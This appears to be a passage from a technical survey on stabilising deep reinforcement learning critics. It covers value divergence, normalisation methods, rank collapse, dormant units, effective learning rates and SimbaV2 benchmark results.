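A high UTD ratio strains an online agent in much the same way as a small fixed dataset does. Hussing and colleagues studied this problem using L2 normalisation of the critic's features rather than layer normalisation, but their evidence concerns the same kind of runaway values. Earlier researchers had blamed failures at high UTD ratios on a "primacy bias", in which an agent overfits its first experiences and then cannot learn from later ones. Their usual remedy was to reset the networks at intervals and retrain them on the stored data.

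Hussing's group doubted that overfitting was the main problem. An overfitted critic would be accurate on the data it has seen and wrong elsewhere, but in their experiment with 1,000 samples, the values diverged on those same samples. Raising the number of updates from 25,000 to 50,000 and 100,000 made the values larger and delayed the start of learning further. During ordinary training with 32 updates per step on a humanoid task, values also diverged at unpredictable times, not only at the start, and the critic's loss rose with them.

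In experiments, keeping the policy close to the recorded actions made the divergence much smaller, which suggests that unseen actions were the cause. Taking the lower of two critics' predictions, the standard remedy for overestimation, was not enough to stop it.

The divergence also depended on the optimiser. Adam averages recent gradients and divides each step by a measure of their recent size. An optimiser that does only the averaging almost eliminated the divergence, while one that does only the division made it even larger than Adam did.

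This seems to conflict with the theory of Yue and colleagues, in which a critic with positive SEEM diverges under either plain gradient descent or Adam. They proved that under Adam the total length of the weights grows at a constant rate during divergence, so the values of an L-layer network grow as the Lth power of time. Their three-layer critics showed this cubic growth. Speed may explain the difference, because plain gradient descent can take a long time to become visibly unstable. Hussing's group also noted that without modern optimisers values can converge too slowly to be useful.

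The group chose L2 normalisation because layer normalisation would not guarantee small features everywhere, and they would have had to switch off its learned scale. They tested L2 normalisation on 15 simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task and critics of two hidden layers of 256 units. The normalised critic clearly outperformed an ordinary critic without resets at both 8 and 32 updates per step. At 8 updates per step, it matched the average performance of an agent with resets at 32, using a quarter of the updates without discarding what the networks had learned.

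Tasks with a simulated dog are unusually hard because its body has many moving parts. Soft actor-critic with resets did no better on them than random actions. With L2 normalisation, a single update per step and no resets, it did very well on all of them. With L2 normalisation, 8 updates per step and resets, it matched TD-MPC2, a more complex system that learns a model of the environment. The researchers suggest that resets help only if the first policy can earn some reward before a reset overwrites it.

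Even with normalisation, performance fell slightly when the number of updates rose from 8 to 32. Resetting only the policy network recovered much of the loss, but resetting both networks worked best, so value divergence was not the only problem. On one hopping task, an agent with the usual pair of normalised critics got stuck, while one with a single normalised critic outperformed full resets. The group argues that taking the lower of two predictions makes the agent too pessimistic to explore. But a single critic was unstable on some other tasks, so normalisation does not replace the second critic in general.

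### Rescaling values instead of features

Researchers can also normalise the predictions and targets instead of the features. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) did this in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* for teams of agents whose separate values a network mixes into one. On expert data, the mixed values grew exponentially. They kept the values stable by subtracting the batch's average prediction from both predictions and targets, then dividing both by the predictions' mean absolute deviation, a measure of spread.

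The method treats the average and the spread as constants, so it only divides the ordinary TD loss by the square of the spread. With a spread of 10, the loss is 100 times smaller but has the same solution. Lee and colleagues argue that this stops the updates from amplifying errors. But in the earlier example, where a single weight grows by 8% per step, dividing the loss would slow the growth but never reverse it. Normalising features can reverse it, as L2 normalisation did in that example, because it changes how much an update at one pair moves the value of the next pair.

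### Which explanations compete

Snyder, Daneshmand and Wei (2025), in *How Does Layer Normalization Improve Deep Q-learning?*, compared normalisation layers offline on four classic control tasks. Their results suggest that layer normalisation may be among the most effective. They used theory and experiments to study four possible reasons for this: less gradient interference, isometry, faster regression and implicit learning-rate decay.

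Gradient interference occurs when an update for one input disturbs the predictions for others. Without it, the network would behave like a lookup table, and the self-exciting loop could not start. Yue and colleagues' kernel measures the same interference, so the two explanations support each other.

Some independent evidence supports this view. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a measure of interference based on squared TD errors correlated with control performance. Target networks reduced interference, while larger hidden layers increased it. Training a network to interfere less improved its performance, especially without a target network. But the correlations also showed that interference was not the only cause of poor performance.

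*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) added layer normalisation to every hidden layer of a DQN variant and changed nothing else. Scores improved across 57 Atari games. In many of the games with large gains, the original network's gradients for different inputs were badly entangled, or its loss curved much more sharply in some directions than in others. The normalised networks that improved tended to have better-behaved gradients. This supports the interference explanation but doesn't establish it, because better gradients could also result from better learning.

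Isometry describes how well a network preserves the geometry of its inputs. In a perfectly isometric set of features, all vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, which is the opposite of co-adaptation. Layer normalisation can make features more isometric by removing a shared offset, as in the four-unit example, but it does not force successive features apart.

Faster regression means the critic fits its current targets in fewer steps. This could explain why normalised agents learn sooner, but not why their values stop diverging. In the earlier two-feature example, errors still grew after the target network was updated, even though the critic fitted each frozen target exactly.

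The explanation that competes most directly with the others is that layer normalisation implicitly decays the learning rate. After layer normalisation, the size of a layer's weights no longer affects its output, so a given update has less effect when the weights are large. Learning therefore slows as the weights grow. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that keeping the effective learning rate constant sometimes harms deep reinforcement learning agents, so part of layer normalisation's benefit probably comes from this slowdown.

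If a linear critic's TD error grows in some direction, it grows at any step size, so smaller steps can only postpone divergence. A decaying learning rate might therefore keep values reasonable until the end of a run without removing the instability. The ceiling, the kernel bound and the stability condition in Gallici's theorem do not depend on such a decay, although the theorem's proof of convergence also requires the step size to decrease. If these three properties explain most of the benefit, a normalised critic should remain stable even when its effective learning rate is constant.

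## Is representation collapse the cause of failure?

Normalisation restrains runaway values, but value networks can also fail in other ways. Their feature vectors may use fewer and fewer directions, and many of their units may become inactive. Researchers often group both kinds of collapse with growing values under the name "plasticity loss", a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data or new targets. If collapse causes training to fail, stabilising values will not be enough to prevent that failure.

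### Three symptoms

Falling rank limits what the final layer can express. If all feature vectors lie along one line, the values of any two states have a fixed ratio, whatever the output weights are.

A dormant ReLU unit, which outputs zero for every input, also receives a zero gradient, so ordinary training cannot reactivate it and the network has one fewer unit to learn with.

Growing values corrupt the targets and mislead the policy.

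These symptoms need not occur together. The table shows three toy networks with three units each, and the features that each computes for two successive states:

| Features of the two states | Dot product | Effective rank | Dormant units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 100) | 10,000 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

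The first network has long and diverse features. Its dot product is very large, which would count as co-adaptation, but its rank is the highest possible for two states. The second network has short, collapsed features and a very small dot product. The third has a dormant unit that does not lower its rank. The predicted values also depend on the output weights. The collapsed network predicts 300 with weights of 1,000, and the first network predicts 0.2 with weights of 0.001.

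Co-adaptation overlaps with collapse only when the feature vectors point in more similar directions, which raises their cosine similarity and eventually lowers their effective rank. If the vectors only grow longer, their effective rank does not change.

### Rank, capacity and dormant units

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues named the loss of effective rank "implicit under-parameterisation", because a large network comes to behave like a small one. In a small maze where they could compute the correct values, a linear layer on the learned features fitted those values worse as the rank fell. The rank fell even when they restarted the network from random weights for every round of targets, but not when it learned from actual returns, so they attributed the fall to bootstrapping.

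Part of their theory concerns repeated, imperfect fitting. Suppose each round of training recovers 90% of one pattern in the targets and 50% of another. Both patterns are equally strong in the rewards, every state leads back to itself, and γ is 0.9. After one round, the weaker pattern is 56% as large as the stronger one. The next targets include that shortfall, so the ratio keeps falling over many rounds until it levels off at 19%. In this example, the mechanism weakens a pattern without eliminating it.

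Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, more directly tested the ability to learn. They took copies of Atari agents' networks from different points in training and gave each 50,000 steps to reproduce the outputs of a random network. In most games, copies from later in training did modestly worse. They also counted the features' singular values above a fixed size, so their measure also treats features that shrink toward zero as collapsed. Among Rainbow agents on hard games, those with a low count mostly stayed below half the human score. They concluded that sufficient rank appears to be necessary for progress but does not guarantee it.

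Their remedy adds ten extra outputs to the features and trains them to keep reproducing a scaled-up version of their initial predictions. It improved Rainbow on average over 57 games, mainly where Rainbow had been far below human level, but slowed learning on some others, including Asteroids. Doubling the width of the feature layer reduced or removed this disadvantage, which suggests that the constraint had left the smaller network too little freedom to fit its task.

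Sokar and colleagues found that the fraction of individual units that are dormant rises as DQN trains, and rises faster with more updates per step. Moving targets appear to be the main reason. On an image-classification task, the fraction fell while the labels stayed fixed and jumped whenever the researchers reshuffled them. On a fixed reinforcement learning dataset, the fraction rose with bootstrapped targets and fell with fixed random targets, so changing data cannot be the main cause.

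Removing the dormant units during training did not affect the agent's performance. The units were contributing nothing, so any harm from dormancy must come from a reduced ability to learn. The group's method, ReDo, gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, which barely changes the current predictions. On 17 Atari games, it prevented the drop in performance that otherwise occurs when DQN is trained at high replay ratios. Making the network two or four times as wide left the dormant fraction about the same and helped much less than ReDo did.

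It is still unclear why particular units die, though a high learning rate is one known contributor. A later study by Sokar and Castro found most dead units in the layer after the image encoder, but *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) points out that they did not test why.

### A wider search weakens the link with rank

The evidence that rank loss causes failure was largely that rank and performance fell together. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this correlation holds across more varied training settings. With one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, Atari agents with higher effective rank scored higher. Over a broad range of models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed rank matched the best scores from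 the narrow search, and some high-rank networks played badly.

Across 256 configurations on Asterix and Gravitar, rank correlated strongly with scores in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks. Dead ReLU units, which always output zero, probably explain the difference. If 400 of 512 units are dead, the rank cannot exceed 112. More units died at higher learning rates. Tanh units rarely die, and switching to them raised the final effective rank by about 67.

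Whether a low rank accompanied poor performance also depended on the stage of training. In the first few updates, the rank often fell below 10 without harm, then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour. Late in long runs, many ReLU units died, the rank often fell to 1, and performance often collapsed with it.

The group also raised the rank directly, with an extra loss that compares the features of an image with those of an altered copy. This loss prevented rank collapse when given a high weight, but it made the agents play worse. Networks trained to imitate the recorded actions kept a higher rank than DQN but scored lower. The imitation networks lost rank too at high learning rates, so bootstrapping cannot be the only cause of rank collapse, although networks trained with TD collapsed at lower learning rates.

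These counterexamples show that effective rank is a poor general guide to performance, but not that severe collapse is harmless. When Gulcehre and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, only networks with extremely low rank played poorly. This broadly agrees with Lyle and colleagues' conclusion that some minimum rank is necessary, although the collapsed networks that scored well show that low rank is not always harmful. Kumar's group never claimed that rank loss was the only problem, and their later DR3 penalty improved one algorithm while lowering its rank.

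### Collapsed critics that keep learning

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the three symptoms within individual runs. It draws on 612 training runs, 67 of which repeat or continue others. Most used soft actor-critic on five simulated robots, with 2 to 16 updates per step. The networks had two hidden layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation, a design chosen because it often diverges. Runs were stopped automatically if the critic's loss passed 100 million or the average absolute value of its estimates passed a million. Stopped runs nearly always reached the loss limit first, when values were around 100,000.

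A critic can keep learning while most of the units in its last hidden layer are dormant. On HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of these units were dormant at every update ratio, yet the guard never stopped a run. At 16 updates per step, values stayed in the hundreds and the median return rose from about 25 early in training to 426 at 60,000 steps.

The agent might still learn better with the revived units. Resetting the critics every 8,000 steps gave a higher return over the last 10,000 steps on all six paired seeds, with a median of 877 compared with 491 without resets. But a reset also replaces every weight and clears the optimiser's state, so the gain may not come from the revived units.

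In Walker2d and Ant at four updates per step, runs that differed only in their random seed had different outcomes, so the group could test for early warning signs. They took measurements at 15,000 steps, long before the first stop at about 33,000, and used them to predict which runs the guard would stop by 80,000. The table gives the AUC for each measure, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stopped run above a randomly chosen surviving one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect forecast.

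| Measure at 15,000 steps | Walker2d (31 of 64 stopped) | Ant (11 of 32 stopped) |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth of the values | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in rank after learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Dormant fraction | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The results for dormancy are no better than chance. They are below 0.5 because the method scores each run with a model fitted to the other runs, which pushes the score of an uninformative measure below chance. Without fitting, the results were 0.53 and 0.43.

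Dormancy also did not change with the number of updates per step, the setting that caused divergence. On Walker2d, the guard stopped none of eight runs at 2 updates per step and all ten at 16, within 30,000 steps. The median dormant fraction was 82% in both groups.

The evidence on rank is less clear. The fall in rank after learning began predicted the stops about as well as the growth in values did. In 24 runs with more frequent measurements, values rose above their baseline in every run. Rank departed from its baseline in 14 of them, at about the same time as values did. The HalfCheetah results don't separate the two effects either, because most of the rank loss was relative to the untrained network, and rank fell by only 5 to 10% after learning began. The study shows that widespread dormancy need not cause divergence, but not whether a continuing loss of rank contributes to it.

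The values of the 33 Walker2d runs that the guard did not stop had also diverged by any realistic standard. These runs ended with a median value of about 104,000, although their returns were only in the hundreds. Early growth therefore mainly separated fast divergence from slow. It was nearly unrelated to the best return a run achieved, with a correlation of 0.14. The median best return was 486 for the stopped runs and 424 for the survivors.

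The title's claim that growing values are not recoverable goes beyond the evidence. The guard ended every run it flagged, so nobody knows whether those runs would have recovered. In three Ant runs that continued to 200,000 steps, values passed 10,000 and later fell more than tenfold. Value estimates in van Hasselt's Atari experiments also climbed past a million and came back down.

Growing values can still be a bad sign over longer periods. Four HalfCheetah runs continued to 200,000 steps. In three of them, values stayed at or below about 300, and returns finished at or near their best. In the fourth, values passed 6,000, and the return fell from a best of 932 to −354 at the end.

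The forecast has been less reliable outside the original data. On Walker2d seeds that Bu and colleagues collected after fixing their method, its AUC was 0.69. With TD3, a related algorithm, it was 0.63, which they could not distinguish from chance. Networks of ordinary width, trained with a smaller batch, had no stops in 24 Walker2d runs at 16 updates per step, so the findings may not apply to standard critics.

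### Methods that restore plasticity

Other work gives reasons to keep treating lost plasticity as a problem. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to two mechanisms. One is a loss of rank in the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of gradient dot products, rather than in the last layer's features. This kernel almost certainly has full rank in a wide network with fresh random weights, but a reinforcement learning agent starts each round from the weights of the last one, so full rank is no longer guaranteed.

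The second mechanism is that new episodes produce smaller gradients as the agent's memory grows. When the k-th episode enters the memory, it makes up 1/k of the data. If the network has already fitted the rest, the initial gradient is only 1/k of what the new episode would produce alone, or a thousandth for the thousandth episode. This scaling is exact only for the last step of an episode, where the target contains no prediction. At earlier steps, the targets move as the network's predictions change, which adds a gradient of its own.

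The group's remedy, sample weight decay, draws recent experience more often. It gives each transition the weight

max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

where w_min keeps old data in use. With T at 100,000 steps, a transition that is 25,000 steps old has a weight of 0.75. The method improved interquartile mean scores by 13.7% to 30.1% in tests on simulated robots and Atari games. On a humanoid running task, the gain was largest at the highest update ratio tested, 5. Favouring old data instead weakened the gradients and lowered the returns.

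Wu and colleagues measured plasticity by how many units receive only weak gradients, not by feature rank or dormant activations, so their results do not contradict Bu's finding on dormancy. Restoring the gradient may also not be the only reason for the gains. Recent data match the current policy more closely, so the method makes training less off-policy, which may weaken the deadly triad.

*R2R2* (2026), which penalises redundancy among features, provides more direct evidence that rank affects performance. On the same humanoid task with 20 updates per step, it kept the effective rank higher and improved performance substantially. The Gaussian penalty of Saheb Pasand and colleagues, which improved PQN on most Atari games, also raised the rank throughout training and left fewer units inactive. They argue that spreading activity over many units keeps gradients flowing through the network. However,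 both penalties change more than the rank, and the Gaussian penalty failed on Freeway despite a higher rank.

Different symptoms may limit an agent in different conditions, which would reconcile these results. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained soft actor-critic on three control tasks with added noise in the observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observation noise increased. In the most difficult noisy settings, though, unstable TD learning became the main cause of failure. *SingularClip* (2026) also treats dormant units and a shrinking effective learning rate as separate mechanisms.

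### What layer normalisation changed

Bu's group also tested layer normalisation on Walker2d at four updates per step. They trained 32 pairs of runs with matching seeds. One run in each pair had layer normalisation after each hidden layer of the critic, and the other did not. All rows except the first give medians.

| Result | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
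| Runs stopped by the guard | 17 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Largest average value in a run | 182,000 | 5,190 |
| Dormant fraction at the end | 83% | 0% |
| Fall in rank after learning began | 24.5% | 5.2% |
| Return over the last 10,000 steps | 252 | 85 |

The returns come from the 15 pairs in which the guard stopped neither run.

The critic's values initially grew more slowly with layer normalisation in 31 of the 32 pairs. They were still far too high for returns of about 85, so normalisation slowed the divergence without making the critic accurate.

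Dormant units may revive because layer normalisation lets gradients reach them. In a plain ReLU layer, a unit that always outputs zero receives no gradient. With layer normalisation before the ReLU, the unit's input still affects the mean and standard deviation of the whole layer, and so the outputs of the active units. The unit therefore still receives a gradient and can become active again. In the earlier example with h = (1, 2, 3, 6), the first unit outputs zero after the ReLU, but raising its input slightly raises the fourth unit's output by about 0.095 times as much.

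Values, dormancy and rank all improved together, so this test cannot show which of these changes kept the guard from stopping the runs. The HalfCheetah results make dormancy an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out the fall in rank.

The lower return is compatible with greater stability, since an unstable critic can still rank actions well enough for the policy to improve, and a stable one may learn slowly. Selection does not obviously explain the lower return. The median over all 32 normalised runs was 90, close to the 85 in the selected pairs. In the earlier Walker2d runs without normalisation, those that the guard stopped had done at least as well as those it did not stop.

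But this result comes from one task run for 80,000 steps, and the researchers warn that such returns do not reflect a well-tuned agent. In contrast, Hussing and colleagues found that L2 normalisation improved returns across 15 control tasks. Layer normalisation may help only when training runs long enough for instability to lower returns more than slow learning does, but Bu's group did not test this.

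Of the three symptoms, normalisation demonstrably reduces the growth of values. The paired test, the kernel analysis and the offline experiments of Yue's group all support this. Normalisation's effect on collapse is less reliable. R2R2 raised the effective rank even in SimbaV2, which already normalises both features and weights, so normalisation alone had not kept the rank as high as it could be. In the noisy control tasks of Bordne and Biedenkapp, resets combined with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

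## Weight growth and the effective learning rate

Normalisation also slows learning as the weights grow, even when the learning rate is constant. Some agents need this slowdown, while others stop learning because of it.

### What happens when the weights double

Suppose that weights θ feed into a normalisation layer, and f(θ) is the output. Multiplying θ by a positive number c also multiplies the layer's input by c, and the normalisation divides it out again, so f(cθ) = f(θ). This property is known as scale invariance. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

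∇f(cθ) = (1/c) ∇f(θ)

For example, suppose the weights are θ = (3, 4) and the output is the first weight divided by the length of θ. The output is then 3/5 = 0.6. Doubling the weights to (6, 8) leaves the output at 0.6 but halves the gradient. The table shows how large one update is relative to the weights. Plain gradient descent here uses a step size of 1, and the last column assumes an optimiser whose steps always have length 0.16.

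| Weights | Length | Gradient | Relative update, gradient descent | Relative update, fixed-length step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.128, −0.096) | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| (6, 8) | 10 | (0.064, −0.048) | 0.8% | 1.6% |

When the norm of the weights doubles, the relative update under gradient descent falls to a quarter of its previous size, because the step is also half as long. With fixed-length steps, it falls to a half. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* therefore defines the effective learning rate as η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for fixed-length steps, where η is the nominal learning rate and θ is the weights. Adam, which rescales its steps, is closer to the fixed-length case.

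Normalisation partly causes this growth. With normalisation, lengthening the weights does not change the output, so the gradient is at right angles to them, and a step at right angles makes a vector longer. By Pythagoras, t steps of length s add ts² to the squared length. (The DeepMind paper gives this linear growth for the length itself, but by this calculation it applies to the square.) Weights that start at length 1 and take steps of 0.01 have a length of 1.4 after 10,000 steps and about 10 after a million, by which point the effective learning rate is a tenth of its original value. Adam's steps are not exactly at right angles to the weights, but in practice the weights usually still grow.

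In a ReLU network without normalisation, growing weights make training unstable instead of slow, because doubling the weights of one layer doubles the gradients of all the others. The DeepMind group compared the two cases by training a small image classifier on random labels and replacing the labels 500 times. Gradients grew to unstable sizes without layer normalisation and shrank sharply with it, and both networks got worse at learning new labels. When the group rescaled the normalised network's weights to their initial length after every change of labels, the network kept learning as well as a fresh one.

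### A helpful decay or a slow halt

A falling learning rate can help by reducing noise or hurt by slowing adaptation, as a running average illustrates. Suppose an estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each new noisy measurement. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the estimate eventually fluctuates around the true value with a standard deviation of 2.3 when the fraction is 0.1, and 0.7 when it is 0.01. But if the true value suddenly changes, the estimate covers 88% of the distance in 20 updates when the fraction is 0.1, and only 18% when it is 0.01.

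A value network needs small steps to learn fine differences between actions, because rewards and next states are partly random. It also needs steps large enough to follow its targets, which move as the policy improves. Weight growth lowers the effective learning rate on a schedule that depends on neither need. This schedule may suit training on a single game for a certain time, but an agent that moves on to another game starts with the small effective learning rate it had at the end of the last one.

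### Normalise-and-project

The DeepMind group's method, normalise-and-project, replaces this accidental schedule with one that the researcher chooses. It has two steps:

1. Put layer normalisation before every nonlinear activation function.
2. After an update, multiply each layer's weights by whatever factor restores their initial length.

The second step preserves the update's change in direction, because rescaling changes only the length of the weight vector. In the example above, a gradient step takes (3, 4) to (3.128, 3.904), turning the vector by 1.8 degrees and increasing its length from 5 to 5.003. Rescaling to length 5 keeps the full turn. For Rainbow, rescaling every 1,000 updates gave almost the same results as rescaling after each one.

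The learned scale and shift of the normalisation layers can also drift, so they need separate treatment. The researchers suggest either rescaling them jointly or pulling the scale gently back toward 1 and the shift toward 0. In most of their single-task runs they did neither, because the drift caused no visible problems. They drop the bias terms of the linear layers, which the learned shift makes redundant.

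To check that weight growth acts as a learning-rate schedule, the group trained pairs of identical image classifiers on the same data in the same order. They let one network's weights grow and projected the other's back after every step to stop them growing. When they also lowered each layer's learning rate in the projected network to match the effective rate in the first, the two networks learned identically, as the theory predicts. A single adjustment for the whole network gave nearly the same learning curve. With no adjustment, there was a small gap between the two networks' curves.

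Normalise-and-project did not reduce accuracy on ordinary supervised tasks. An ImageNet classifier had 77.3% accuracy with it and 77.1% without it, and a language model with 400 million parameters predicted 45.7% of tokens correctly with it and 44.8% without it.

### Agents that depended on the hidden decay

When the DeepMind group trained Rainbow on 57 Atari games, with four runs per game, the agent often played worse with a constant effective learning rate than when its weights were allowed to grow. In some games, the agent with the constant effective rate did not improve at all. This was surprising because DQN and Rainbow normally use a constant learning rate, since their targets keep moving, so keeping the effective rate constant might be expected to help too.

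An explicit schedule that lowered the learning rate linearly from 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ over the first half of training solved the problem. With this schedule, normalise-and-project outperformed plain Rainbow, Rainbow with layer normalisation, and its own constant-rate version. In several games, the score rose sharply near the end of the decay. Changing the final learning rate often shifted the learning curve earlier or later, which suggests that the agents could not master some part of the game until the rate was low enough. On a subset of the games, faster decay gave quick early progress followed by a plateau, while decay over the whole run left too little time at low rates.

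Layer normalisation is supposed to help by smoothing the loss and preventing overestimated values, and neither benefit should require a falling learning rate. Since a constant rate removed much of the improvement, the group argues that these benefits either are irrelevant to optimisation or depend on the falling rate. But a lower score does not mean that the values diverged. Rainbow's categorical critic can only predict values within a fixed range, so these runs could not show whether normalisation prevents divergence at a constant effective rate. They are better evidence that noisy value estimates need small steps late in training.

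The hidden decay in the effective learning rate became harmful when the task changed. The group trained a single agent on ten games in a row, with 20 million frames for each, and then went through all ten again. They restarted the optimiser and its schedule at every change of game but kept the weights. On its second visit to each game, the agent with normalise-and-project learned about as well as a newly initialised network, while Rainbow did poorly with or without layer normalisation. Restarting the nominal learning rate does not fully restore the effective rate if the weight norm is still large.

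### SimbaV2 step by step

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the same idea into SimbaV2, a complete architecture for robot control. Its predecessor, Simba, combines layer normalisation with shortcut connections and weight decay. SimbaV2 keeps both its features and its weights on a hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length 1 in a space of many dimensions. It uses soft actor-critic as its base algorithm.

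**Input.** The network first uses running statistics to rescale each entry of the observation to mean zero and variance one. It then appends a constant, 3, and divides the resulting vector by its length. The constant preserves information about magnitude, as the constant feature of 1 did in the earlier example. For instance, the rescaled observations (1, 0) and (2, 0) become (0.32, 0, 0.95) and (0.55, 0, 0.83).

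Every linear layer has weight vectors of length 1 and no bias. After each gradient update, the algorithm rescales each weight vector to length 1. A separate learned vector scales the layer's outputs, so the network can still make some outputs larger than others.

**Blocks.** Each block multiplies the features by a weight matrix that makes them four times as wide, rescales them, applies a ReLU, multiplies by another matrix to restore the original width, and divides the result by its length. Call the block's input h and this result h̃. An ordinary shortcut connection would add the two, and the sum could grow from block to block. SimbaV2 interpolates between them instead and normalises once more:

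h ← L2-normalise( (1 − α) h + α h̃ )

The network learns a separate α for each feature. In the standard critic, which has two blocks, every α starts at 1/3. If h = (1, 0) and h̃ = (0, 1), the average is (0.67, 0.33) and the new feature vector is (0.89, 0.45). The block turns its input by about 27 degrees without changing its length.

**Output.** The critic is categorical, with 101 possible returns between −5 and 5.

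**Rewards.** Returns must fit into this range in every task, so the algorithm divides each reward by the larger of the running standard deviation of the discounted return and a fifth of the largest return so far. With a standard deviation of 20 and a largest return of 200, it divides by 40, and the best return becomes 5. When an agent succeeds every time, its returns hardly vary, and dividing by their standard deviation alone would push them out of range. The algorithm does not subtract the mean, because shifting all rewards can change which policy is best in tasks whose episodes end early.

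SimbaV2 uses no weight decay and no resets. Adam's learning rate falls from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ during training, and the weight vectors do not grow, so the effective rate falls only about threefold. Lee and colleagues measured the ratio of gradient length to weight length in Simba and SimbaV2. The ratio rose in Simba's early layers and fell in its output layers, but stayed steady in SimbaV2. They call this ratio the effective learning rate, but it leaves out Adam's rescaling of each step, so it does not equal the relative size of the actual updates.

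### Results on 57 control tasks

Lee and colleagues trained SimbaV2 for a million steps on each of 57 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. The scores below use a different scale for each benchmark. On MuJoCo, a score of 1 equals that of the older algorithm TD3. DeepMind Control scores have a maximum of 1, MyoSuite scores are success rates, and a score of 1 on HumanoidBench counts as success. A low UTD ratio means at most 2, and a high one means at least 8.

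| Tasks | Simba, low UTD | SimbaV2, low UTD | Simba, high UTD | SimbaV2, high UTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (5) | 1.147 | 1.617 | 1.175 | 1.598 |
| DeepMind Control, easy (21) | 0.864 | 0.874 | 0.866 | 0.876 |
| DeepMind Control, hard (7) | 0.706 | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.769 |
| MyoSuite (10) | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.834 | 0.866 |
| HumanoidBench (14) | 0.606 | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.822 |
| All 57 | 0.780 | 0.892 | 0.818 | 0.911 |

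SimbaV2's overall advantage over Simba is well outside the 95% confidence intervals, which are about ±0.03 at low ratios and ±0.04 at high ones. With one update per step, SimbaV2 scored 0.848, more than Simba did at its highest ratio. But MuJoCo and HumanoidBench, which make up a third of the tasks, account for about three quarters of the gain at low ratios, and the two architectures are hard to tell apart on the 28 DeepMind Control tasks.

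The group then varied the critic's width from 128 to 1,024 units, which raised its parameter count from 0.3 to 17.8 million. On the hard DeepMind Control tasks, which involve simulated dogs and humanoids, both architectures improved with size. On five hard HumanoidBench tasks, they performed about equally at the smallest size, but Simba then plateaued while SimbaV2 kept improving. This difference would be expected if larger networks need tighter normalisation, but it appeared on only one of the two benchmarks.

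Lee and colleagues raised the number of updates for a similar purpose. Without resets, Simba stopped improving at an update-to-data ratio of 2 on the hard DeepMind Control tasks and 1 on the hard HumanoidBench tasks, and periodic resets helped it improve further. SimbaV2 did slightly worse with resets, which suggests that it had lost less plasticity. Lee and colleagues describe its improvement with more updates as consistent, though most of it came at the lower ratios. On the hard DeepMind Control tasks, its mean score was 0.669, 0.729, 0.769 and 0.759 at ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

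SimbaV2 also did well offline with an added penalty for departing from the recorded actions. It averaged 86.7 over nine D4RL robot datasets, compared with 74.6 for TD3+BC, which uses the same kind of penalty, and 87.2 for TD7+BC, the best of the other methods.

### Which parts mattered

Because SimbaV2 changes the loss, the rewards and the normalisation all at once, its lead over Simba does not show what each contributed. The group removed or altered one component at a time, with three runs per task:

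| Change to SimbaV2 | Mean over 57 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.892 |
| No L2 normalisation of the input | 0.809 |
| Input normalised without the added constant | 0.810 |
| Squared error instead of the categorical loss | 0.846 |
| No reward scaling | 0.852 |
| Constant learning rate | 0.863 |
| No limit on scaled returns | 0.868 |

Changing the initial values of the scaling and interpolation vectors made little difference. The intervals are about ±0.04 to ±0.06, so the ranking of the smaller effects is uncertain. Normalising the input without the constant was no better than not normalising it, so the projection helps only if it preserves magnitude.

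Two of these rows are relevant to whether normalisation works only by slowing learning. With a constant learning rate, and therefore no decay from any source, SimbaV2 still scored 0.863, far above Simba. With squared error, which does not confine the predictions to a fixed range, it scored 0.846 while its effective learning rate fell only about threefold, compared with sixtyfold under Rainbow's explicit schedule. A normalised critic can evidently perform well without a large hidden decay in its learning rate, although a moderate decay helps. Both tests kept the reward scaling, which may have helped keep training stable.

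None of these changes removes the weight projection or the normalisation inside the blocks, which are the core of the method. To test their effect, Lee and colleagues built Simba+, a version of Simba with the categorical critic and reward scaling but without hyperspherical normalisation. On the hard DeepMind Control tasks, Simba+ also improved with size, but did slightly worse than SimbaV2 at larger sizes. With more updates, Simba and Simba+ both levelled off at an update-to-data ratio of 2, while SimbaV2 kept improving. They conclude that hyperspherical normalisation is necessary for using more updates.

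That claim is too strong for the data. SimbaV2's mean on these seven tasks rose from 0.729 at a ratio of 2 to 0.759 at a ratio of 8, but the intervals overlap (0.66 to 0.79 and 0.67 to 0.84), so the increase could be chance. The group also tested Simba+ only on the benchmark where Simba had improved with size. Nobody has checked whether Simba+ would plateau on the HumanoidBench tasks, where a larger critic helped SimbaV2 but not Simba.

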